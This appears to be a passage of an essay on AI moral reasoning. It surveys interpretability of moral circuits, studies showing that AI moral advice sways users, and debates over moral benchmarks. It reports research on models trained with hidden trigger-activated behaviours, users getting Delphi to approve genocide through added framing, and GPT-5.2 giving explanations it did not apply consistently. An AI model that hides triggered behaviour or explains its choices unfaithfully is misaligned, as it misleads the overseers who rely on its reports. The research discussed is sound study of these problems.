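COAI's *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 project in which Schacht and Lanquillon looked for neurons that deal with morality. They gave models pairs of opposing statements, such as "Providing shelter and food to the homeless is our fundamental duty" and a denial of any such duty. They called a neuron moral if it was more active for the moral statement in at least 55% to 60% of pairs and the average difference was large enough. They found the clearest signals for care, sanctity and liberty, and more diffuse ones for loyalty and fairness. When they switched off the care neurons in some models, the replies became less empathetic.

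The 60% consistency threshold is low, because with twenty pairs a neuron that responded at random would reach it about a quarter of the time. Ablation gives some protection against such chance results, but it sometimes affected grammar too, and some sanctity neurons overlapped with patterns of punctuation. A less empathetic tone also doesn't show that the model reached a different verdict.

A harder problem is that moral statements differ from neutral ones in more than morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) used 227 pairs of phrases to separate morality from these other differences. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in manners, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party, or in prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. A third group involved no judgement of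 anyone's conduct. Five people checked the pairs without knowing the intended categories.

In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues had already picked out the ten attention heads that looked most specifically moral. Using pairs of phrases, one better and one worse, they copied each head's output from the better phrase into a run on the worse one and measured how far the answer moved. The ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence or manners (a ratio of 1.00), so the models relied on them as much to judge a rude remark as to judge a theft. The heads did matter to moral judgement. On 400 scenarios from a standard ethics benchmark, removing them reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

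Liga and colleagues also tested "features", patterns that a second program extracts from the hidden state. In one model, 91 features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". Their average activity rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when neutral prompts ended in "morally", and fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced that word in moral prompts.

The models did have information about which standard applied. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time. But removing that information weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. A model could therefore judge the woman negatively for missing appointments because it classes this as careless, using the same heads it uses for moral wrongs. Researchers who found those heads active would know that the model had evaluated her,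 but not whether it had done so on moral grounds.

### Whether neurons are becoming readable

Many researchers have doubted that studying neurons would work much better, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Cammarata recalls a well-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so unrelated concepts end up sharing one.

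In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in a related model raised its text-prediction errors by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

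Research at Anthropic supports part of this view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron helps produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it look incoherent together, but it contributes the same thing each time. They also found that a single fact usually involves many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact.

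If this holds for moral judgements, researchers may one day be able to list the concepts that lowered the woman's place, but the list could be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per word to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Premise 4 requires an explanation that the evaluator can understand. A list of ten thousand clearly labelled neurons would be faithful, but five committee members could not use it until somebody had summarised it, and a summary can mislead in the ways that LIME and SHAP do.

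### Arvan's argument that interpretation must fail

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks the whole effort is hopeless. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan claims to have proved that nobody can know whether a language model has learned a harmful interpretation of its goals until it misbehaves. The argument comes from the philosophy of science:

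1. Large models are so complex that researchers have to work out what they have learned mostly by observing their outputs and internal activity.
2. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions, including functions that behave well in every case observed so far and badly later.
3. The observations are therefore no better evidence for the harmless function than for the harmful ones.

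Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably interpret what a large model has learned or ensure that it will act on human values. For the second premise, Arvan adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but also "grue", which means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, a program with a perfect record of fair rankings may be following the rule "rank fairly until 2028, then penalise missed appointments".

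The second premise is true of everything people learn from experience. A surgeon who has ranked patients fairly for twenty years might also be following a rule that changes in 2028, but nobody thinks that makes her record worthless. The third step does not follow from the second, because two hypotheses can fit the evidence equally well without being equally credible. We would need a special reason to expect training to produce a rule with an arbitrary date in it. Arvan could answer that language models have surprised their developers many times. That is a good reason for caution, but it is an argument from past experience, so it cannot support a claim that such evidence proves nothing.

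People have only observations of emeralds, but they have a neural network's entire function, down to the last weight, and lack only a description short enough to follow. A model that was going to change its behaviour in 2028 would already contain some part that responds to the date. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied models trained to have hidden behaviours, including some that appear only after a trigger. Comparing each model's neurons with those of the version before that training helped an auditor find the behaviours. Researchers therefore do not always have to wait for a model to misbehave. However, the auditor had an earlier version for comparison, and somebody had planted the behaviours.

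A more modest version of Arvan's argument still holds, because inspection can make hidden rules less likely but cannot yet rule them out. Researchers describe a neuron by looking at a sample of the texts that activate it, and the neuron may do something else on a text that nobody has tried. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related point about Goodfire's results, recalling that researchers in the field hoped to predict how models would behave in unexpected situations. A harmful rule could also be among the few per cent of neurons that Cammarata does not yet understand.

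Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes inspection more urgent.

### How much understanding each use needs

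The committee may not need complete understanding either. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) consider programs that make moral decisions with some autonomy, and propose that the level of interpretability required should depend on the system. They rank four levels by difficulty of construction: a black box, a black box with post-hoc explanations, a system whose learning process people understand formally, and one that gives an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

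Vijayaraghavan and Badea recommend that a system with a single purpose come with at least some guarantees about its behaviour, which may be statistical. A general-purpose system should also explain its steps on the task in question. For people to trust a black box, its explanations or decision patterns should at least be consistent across important groups, such as older and younger patients. The more a system can do and the more people it affects, the more of it people should understand. They stress that they are proposing general rules on limited evidence.

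The principle is sensible, but the number of purposes a system has is a poor guide to what a committee needs. A program that only ranks kidney patients has one purpose, yet a patient could die because of its ranking. A language model that ranks patients from their letters is general-purpose but does the same job, so a patient's claim to an explanation probably should not depend on which system the hospital bought. Vijayaraghavan and Badea also saw chains of thought as a promising way to provide step-by-step explanations. Later evidence shows that written reasoning can be unfaithful, so a hospital could nominally meet their highest standard and still not know what had affected its rankings.

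Evaluators would do better to choose the level of explanation according to what they want to find out. To learn whether the missed appointments affected this ranking, they need only change the file and run the model again. To learn whether the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote about fairness, a well-tested probe may be enough. To predict how the model will rank patients unlike any it has ranked before, they need some knowledge of the mechanism, which current methods are weakest at providing.

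If these methods improve enough, researchers could give the committee a complete and correct account of the woman's place in the ranking. It might show that her four years of expected graft survival moved her down a long way, her six years on dialysis moved her up a little, and her missed appointments had no effect. The members would then know the model's motivating reasons better than they know one another's. A surgeon who thinks organs should go where they will last longest would approve the ranking, and a nurse who thinks six years of waiting should count for more would reject it. Both could accept the account as correct, because they disagree about how much each consideration should count rather than how much it did.

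## What people do with the explanations they are given

Researchers may one day be able to give the committee a faithful account of the woman's ranking, but premise 4 also requires the members to understand it. Asking the members would not settle whether they do, because an explanation can make people feel they understand a system without enabling them to do anything new. Researchers therefore measure two abilities. People who understand the kidney program should be able to predict where it will put the next patient, and they should notice when it makes a mistake.

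Testing whether people can predict a system's behavior is easier than testing whether they notice its mistakes, because researchers only have to compare a person's guess with what the system does next, even if nobody agrees on what it ought to do. Testing whether people notice mistakes requires agreed answers, which disputed moral cases lack if premise 2 is true, so most experiments on catching errors use other kinds of questions.

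### Predicting the next answer

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks whether dolphins swim, and a model answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim. The user will then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

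In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a factual yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

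Participants' notes suggest why the gain was so small. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the second question, but could do harm when it was merely persuasive. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead people to drop a correct prediction.

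A gain of two points means more if there was little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the accuracy of predictions without the explanation and A₁ is the accuracy with it. A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative score means it made predictions less accurate. Hong and Roth's participants would score 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5%. Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and got scores between 11% and 37%. But their predictors were other language models, and a committee member might not be able to use an explanation that helps a model. The tasks also differed, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

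For the ten models the researchers examined most closely, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died again. The researchers collected only one answer to each question, so some of these reversals could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

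An evaluator who read only the first explanation would have found a principle that many philosophers take seriously. The second case shows that GPT-5.2 did not apply that principle consistently, and an evaluator can see this without deciding who should have died.

### Moral advice that contradicts itself

In everyday use, people rarely see a second case. They ask for advice, get a recommendation with some reasons, and make up their minds.

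In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, they report in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans and asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, the person can divert the trolley towards one person. In another, they can push a stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers analysed only the 767 participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was.

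In the bridge version, 63% of participants advised by ChatGPT to push thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those advised not to. If one answer is right, ChatGPT must have moved some people away from it. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. In a follow-up study with 1,925 participants, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, although it had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions.

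*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tests whether it was ChatGPT's arguments that moved people, by deleting the argument from some of the answers and leaving only the recommendation. The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants then thought it right to push the stranger.

| Named source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
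|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| A moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| A moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference, although participants found advice with an argument more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that facing a dilemma is unpleasant, so people accept any advice that offers a way out and then persuade themselves that it was sensible. But few people ever have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and participants might treat advice about their own lives more critically.

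### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it could sell for $300 online. Participants in Britain marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

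In Study 1, 189 people judged six dilemmas after reading advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some of them that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a doctorate in philosophy. People who got selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who got altruistic advice. The advisor's name had no significant effect on their answers, even though they rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, versus 51.1 for the AI).

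In Study 2, 490 people tried the advisor before seeing its advice on a dilemma. They judged the dilemma, then asked "AdviceAI" their own questions. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who were not doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then saw advice about the original dilemma, supposedly from the same system but actually taken from Study 1, and judged the dilemma again.

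Participants had noticed the difference in quality, rating the useful version's advice 38.0 and the useless version's −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50, a gap of 3.4 standard deviations. But this difference did not detectably change how far the final advice moved their answers. In the fitted statistical model, selfish advice shifted answers about 18 points towards the selfish option in both groups. Altruistic advice shifted them about 6 points the other way after the useful version and 11 after the useless one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

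In Study 3, all 663 people used the useful version and received selfish advice about the dilemma. One group got the reasons from the earlier studies, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another got a recommendation without reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group read that laptops "are known to become sentient" and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

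The recommendation alone moved participants' answers 6.9 points towards selling online, while absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. The type of reasons accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how answers changed (partial η² = 0.10). Good reasons did not move answers significantly further than no reasons, but participants who read them were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink.

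Landes and colleagues describe this as deference because the recommendation itself seems to have persuaded people. They say it is not blind because absurd reasons cancelled the effect. In their view, people check whether advice "seems good enough" and accept it if nothing is obviously wrong. The advice was only one influence among others, since the average answer in the groups given good reasons or no reasons was still on the altruistic side, at 16.9.

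The results could also mean that participants supplied the obvious reason themselves. The bare recommendation was followed by a reminder that the uncle had offered $200 and that the laptop might sell for $300, which is the main reason for selling it online. Someone who had first thought only of the promise could read this, give the money more weight and change her answer without deferring to anyone. Participants who got good reasons did report more new considerations, but the prospect of a future technology upgrade adds little to the extra $100 that would pay for it. A better test would use a dilemma whose description leaves out the decisive reason, such as a case where committee members have overlooked a drug on a patient's medication list.

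The study may also have missed a modest effect. Its published averages imply that good reasons moved people about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation, and that gap could be real or due to chance. Squirrels are also an easy test, and the experiment does not show whether people would reject a respectable-sounding reason that was irrelevant or false, which the kidney committee would be more likely to encounter.

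### When reasons do add influence

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, got a different result with 165 people in Russia. Participants judged 18 dilemmas after hearing answers from a supposed AI, which was actually a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, it gave answers that the researchers had chosen because most people would reject them. Participants conformed 0.80 standard deviations more when the voice added a sentence or two of moral philosophy than when it gave only its answer. When it gave reasons, the supposed AI influenced participants about as much as a group of people who all gave the unpopular answer.

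This experiment was much smaller, and the paper explains its measure confusingly. The researchers measure conformity by how close participants' answers were to certain reference answers, but say they derived those reference answers from a control group whose views the AI was supposed to contradict. The interviews do support their interpretation. People who heard bare answers tended to think the AI was wrong, and one supposed that it "has not been fully trained yet". People who also heard reasons were more inclined to think it knew about ethics.

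These results may differ from Krügel's and Landes's because the verdicts were different. There are obvious reasons to push the stranger and to sell the laptop online, so people can find either recommendation acceptable without an argument. They may dismiss a verdict that looks plainly wrong unless an argument makes it seem respectable. Nobody has tested this directly, but if it is true, fluent reasons have the most influence on the verdicts that should make an evaluator suspicious.

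### Catching mistakes

When the right answers are known, researchers can measure separately whether an explanation helps people accept good advice and whether it helps them reject bad advice, which overall accuracy does not show.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people rejected only about 40% of wrong advice with or without them. Accepting more advice improves results when most of it is right, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could conclude that explanations had made its staff better at judging an AI's advice.

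In the same experiment, some participants saw separately what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the written specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI's advice more often, although it was no more accurate in those cases. When the conclusions conflicted, people's decisions did not change. A committee could make the same mistake of treating agreement as a sign of accuracy if two programs trained on the same old rankings both put the woman near the bottom.

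*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI's suggestion differed from a person's first choice. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched to the suggestion almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience switched less often, but whether they switched depended more on whether the suggestion was right (51.1%) or wrong (36.9%).

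Some studies are more encouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments. In the one on RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone did. Elsewhere in the paper, explanations were associated with the most agreement when the AI was right and the most recovery when it was wrong, so their effect depended on the task. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI's help, and some found its errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence, which they could also see.

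Withholding the model's answer may also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions that a model was unsure about, 76 of which it had got wrong. Seeing the model's two leading answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it had got wrong. That imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.

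The experiment closest to moral judgement concerned people reporting illegal content online under the EU's Digital Services Act. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each option instead of arguing for one. When the AI was wrong, people relied on it less and so made better decisions, but when it was right, they took longer to decide. The approach did not reliably improve the reasons they wrote for their reports. People can therefore get better at avoiding an AI's mistakes without getting better at justifying their decisions.

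### Explanations that an evaluator can check

The kidney program's explanation to the committee might be that its ranking "balances medical benefit with fairness to every patient". This is easy to understand and pleasant to read, but no fact about the forty patients could show that it was false. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic, and a vague explanation gives them little to check even if they do look closely.

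The program might instead report that the woman's graft will probably fail within four years, and that she would rank twelfth if it were expected to last ten. A transplant doctor can assess the forecast from her file, preferably before seeing where the program ranked her. The committee can test the claim about her ranking by rerunning the program with the ten-year figure.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models that researchers had trained to explain their own behaviour. The models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their answers, and these were often wrong. The explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained models would do, but made stronger models' predictions worse. A precise claim is valuable because people can check whether it is false, but if nobody does, it may mislead them more than a vague one would.

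The committee can test its own understanding in a similar way. Each member predicts how the program will rank twenty altered files before reading the explanation, and predicts again afterwards. If the share of correct predictions rises from 60% to 80%, the explanation has halved their errors. If only their confidence rises, the explanation has reassured them without helping them understand how the program works.

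Some of the altered files should come in pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the patient's address. The members can then see whether the program follows the principle given in its explanation. GPT-5.2 failed to do this when the men and women were swapped.

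## Standards for a correct moral answer

A program may treat paired cases consistently and still be wrong, for example by penalising every patient who misses appointments. To say that the woman's place is wrong, the committee needs a standard for judging the verdict itself. According to premise 2, the parties to disputed moral cases share no such standard.

In 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for ethical machines. Many have been proposed since. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, describe tests built from fables, everyday dilemmas and psychologists' questionnaires, but conclude that the field still has no agreed way to compare systems.

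### Agreement with ordinary people

The simplest proposal is that a verdict is correct if most people in a chosen population would give it.

Two projects made this approach well known. In 2020 the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short examples about justice, duty, virtue, wellbeing and everyday morality. They tried to avoid controversial cases, and for the longer stories, from Reddit, they used only posts on which at least 95% of voters agreed. A year later, the Allen Institute for AI put online a model called Delphi, trained on 1.7 million human judgements. Delphi agreed with human annotators on about 92% of test questions, but users soon found that it approved of terrible acts, including genocide, if they added that the act would make everybody happy.

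Some newer tests work similarly. Dennis and colleagues describe one, MoralBench, which bases its scores on how people answered the same psychological questionnaires.

Majority opinion is a good standard where people's expectations help determine what is right. Whether it is rude to arrive twenty minutes late for dinner depends largely on what local hosts expect. A majority can also be good evidence about questions that do not depend on opinion. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. And people who grew up with the same prejudice do not judge independently, so asking more of them adds little.

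When Gallup asked Americans in 1958 about marriage between Black and white people, 4% approved. In 2021, 94% did. A benchmark based on majority opinion in 1958 would have penalised a model for seeing nothing wrong with such a marriage. Almost everyone now thinks the earlier majority was mistaken, but the later majority's disagreement doesn't explain why. An explanation has to include a reason, such as that a couple's race harms nobody and gives others no right to interfere.

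### Being indistinguishable from a human

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test to get around disagreements about ethical standards. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Their version restricts the conversation to morality. If judges could not identify the machine more often than chance, it would count as a moral agent by this criterion.

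They also considered giving judges descriptions of what a person and a machine had actually done and asking them to identify the machine, but noticed that a machine could fail this test by behaving better than the person. Suppose committees ranking patients for kidney transplants placed those with foreign surnames unfairly low in one meeting out of twenty, and a program never did. A judge who saw enough rankings could identify the program by its fairness. To pass, the program would have to discriminate about as often as the committees did.

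Allen and colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say whether either the machine or the human is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges do not rate it below the human.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tested both ideas on 286 American adults. They used ten short scenarios, including an armed robbery and a man wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each scenario, participants read two explanations of why the act was or was not wrong, one written by GPT-4 and the other by a student in an introductory philosophy course. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer.

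Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. Their ratings for compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly. These results meant that GPT-4 passed the comparative test. The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. Between 58% and 82% chose correctly, depending on the pair, so GPT-4 failed the original test.

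Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers by their quality. Length was another clue, since GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, and 70% of participants said they noticed a difference in length. Neither explanation implies that GPT-4 failed because its moral judgement was worse.

GPT-4's success on the comparative test is also weak evidence that its judgement was better. The average score for agreement was −2.1, on a scale from −10 (always preferred GPT-4) to 10 (always preferred the student). Without ties, that would mean participants preferred GPT-4 in about six pairs out of ten. In the robbery example, both passages condemn the robber, so participants who preferred GPT-4's passage were not preferring its verdict. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the ratings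 to the passages' writing style.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that moral Turing tests measure how well a machine talks about morality. Someone can say that helping people is good and never help anyone. Dennis and colleagues make a similar distinction with the example of a chatbot asked to make pornographic images of someone's former partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement if it states that this is wrong, and a moral decision if it refuses. A model could reliably state that such requests are wrong without refusing them.

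Thomas and Hussain think that replacing conversation with descriptions of actions does not solve the problem, because a description is not an action. This seems too strict, since an accurate record of what a system did when people relied on it is good evidence of how it behaves. The more serious problem is that the test gives judges no standard for deciding which conduct in the record was better, so whoever counts the votes is left to resolve their disagreements.

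### Approval by readers or experts

Another possible standard is that moral advice is correct if informed people approve of it after reading it. This standard allows for advice that most people would not have thought of themselves. For example, a reader can recognise that a letter addresses what matters in a family quarrel even if she could not have written it.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' questions in The New York Times column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The Decoder reports that they judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and that nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly. In an earlier part of the study, people rated a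 GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such findings because the column's questions are so difficult.

That difficulty matters because the raters had no answer key. Unless they could recognise better advice, their ratings do not show that GPT-4o gave it. If they could recognise it more reliably than Appiah, it is unclear why his expertise should be the benchmark. If they could not, the ratings may reflect how clear or reassuring the advice was. Dillion and colleagues accurately say that they measured perceived expertise.

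Readers' approval is least reliable when the right advice is unwelcome. Suppose a man asks whether he must repay $2,000 that his sister has forgotten she lent him. One reply gently says that families should not keep accounts and that she would want him to be happy, while the other says he should repay her. Many readers might find the first reply kinder and more thoughtful, but if he followed it, his sister would not get her money back.

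Replacing the readers with ethicists would help when mistakes come from overlooking something, but less when ethicists disagree about what matters. If a panel approves the woman's place by five votes to four, replacing one member could reverse the result. The hospital would also have to decide who counts as a moral expert, which is itself difficult.

### Conformity to stated norms

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) reject imitation as a standard. They argue that a machine could pass the test by deception or poor reasoning, and that comparing it with people may hold it to a lower standard than it could meet. They prefer verification, which means designing a system whose reasoning people can see and that explicitly represents how its decisions follow from norms. Engineers can then check in advance how it will behave.

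By one standard, a verdict is correct if it follows from the stated norms and the facts. Suppose a hospital uses a program to rank patients for kidney transplants, and its published rule gives a patient one point for each year on dialysis and one for each year the graft will probably last. A woman with six years on dialysis and four years of expected graft survival gets ten points. If the program ranks her below someone with nine, it has broken the rule. A review committee can check this by adding up the points, even if the program is a neural network that nobody understands.

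Arnold and Scheutz want transparency as well because checking with a calculator covers only lists that already exist. If the rule also forbids using a patient's address, a list that matches the points does not prove that the program would never use an address to break a tie. An engineer who can follow every step from the file to the score can rule this out for future patients too. Arnold and Scheutz's standard therefore requires something like premise 4, but for the system as a whole and before it is in use. The committee may not need a separate explanation of each ranking afterwards.

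However, somebody has to choose the norms first. Suppose the hospital's rule also subtracts two points for each missed appointment. The woman missed five, so she has no points. Engineers could verify that the program applies this rule correctly, but that would not make her place fair. Verification would at least show that the fault lies in the rule, and the committee could then argue about changing it.

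Norms also have to be precise enough to apply. If a rule requires the program to make "reasonable allowance for hardship", someone must decide whether two bus rides to the clinic are a hardship and how many points they are worth. Engineers can verify that the program uses a given definition of hardship, but they cannot verify in the same way that the definition is good.

### The argument that no moral benchmark is possible

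In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether a system is ethical. Their argument has several parts:

1. A benchmark for ethics needs the morally correct answer to each case.
2. Surveys show what people think is correct. It does not follow that a machine ought to do what they say.
3. Researchers often use moral dilemmas as test cases, but dilemmas have no right answer by design.
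4. There are correct answers to collect only if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and only if people can discover those facts. Philosophers disagree about this, so researchers cannot take it for granted.
5. Even if moral realism is true, a system will meet more kinds of situation than any dataset can contain.

The main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose who should die when a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident. Players choose between more and fewer people, younger and older people, or people of higher and lower social status. A developer could score a car by how closely its choices match the average player's. If the car scored well, the company could advertise it as more ethical than competitors' cars, although the score would measure only its agreement with the players.

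The second step is correct that "most players would spare the doctor" does not imply that the car should, but evidence can support a conclusion without implying it. A court may have good reason to believe a witness, even though testimony doesn't make a defendant guilty. Just as courts can sometimes check testimony against other evidence, researchers could check people's moral judgements against cases where the answer is not in doubt. But someone who is reliable about those cases may not be reliable about who should get a kidney.

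LaCroix and Luccioni explain that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem to think about abortion. People have fewer settled opinions about trolleys, so she could examine a principle without starting the usual argument about abortion. Philosophers also use such dilemmas to show where theories conflict. A utilitarian would push a stranger off a bridge to save five people, but a follower of Kant would refuse because that uses the stranger as a means. If a researcher marks one of these answers correct, an AI's score depends on which theory the researcher prefers.

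Moral dilemmas may have right answers. Many philosophers use the bridge case as an objection to utilitarianism, which makes sense only if they think that pushing the stranger is wrong. But a dilemma cannot have an answer key that all sides accept, so it is a bad test of correctness. Researchers can still use dilemmas for other purposes, such as finding out which values a model tends to favour. DailyDilemmas, one of the tests that Dennis and colleagues describe, does this with 1,360 everyday conflicts, without treating either choice as correct.

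In the fourth step, LaCroix and Luccioni point out that some philosophers think moral claims express attitudes and cannot be true or false, while others think all moral claims are false. On either view, a benchmark might measure agreement with people's attitudes or customs, but it could not measure agreement with moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni do not claim that moral realism is false.

LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that researchers could test moral answers even if there are no moral facts. Unicorns do not exist, yet researchers can test whether a program tells pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the pictures are real, and that data about fictional things can be accurate when people largely agree about them.

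People largely agree that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. If agreement is enough for a unicorn benchmark, it should also be enough for a benchmark of moral cases like this one. LaCroix and Luccioni could say that such a benchmark would measure convention, not ethics. That may be true, but a hospital can reject a program for approving of torture without settling whether moral facts exist.

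The four-premise argument also doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist. Premise 1 requires a standard that the parties share, whatever makes it true. The committee has such a standard if all five members agree that nobody should be able to buy a higher place, even if there are no moral facts. If moral facts do exist, the committee still lacks a standard when the surgeon and the nurse cannot agree on what those facts are.

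The fifth step, which LaCroix and Luccioni call the long tail problem, limits what a benchmark can show but does not make benchmarks impossible. Suppose a program makes no clear mistakes on 3,000 cases that researchers picked at random from the kind it will handle. They can then be about 95% confident that it makes such mistakes less than once in 1,000 cases. But if it makes one disastrous mistake in every 100,000 cases, the test had only a 3% chance of finding it. Tests for medical software and aircraft parts have the same limit, and people still use them. For moral decisions, the worry is that someone may die in one of the rare cases that the test missed.

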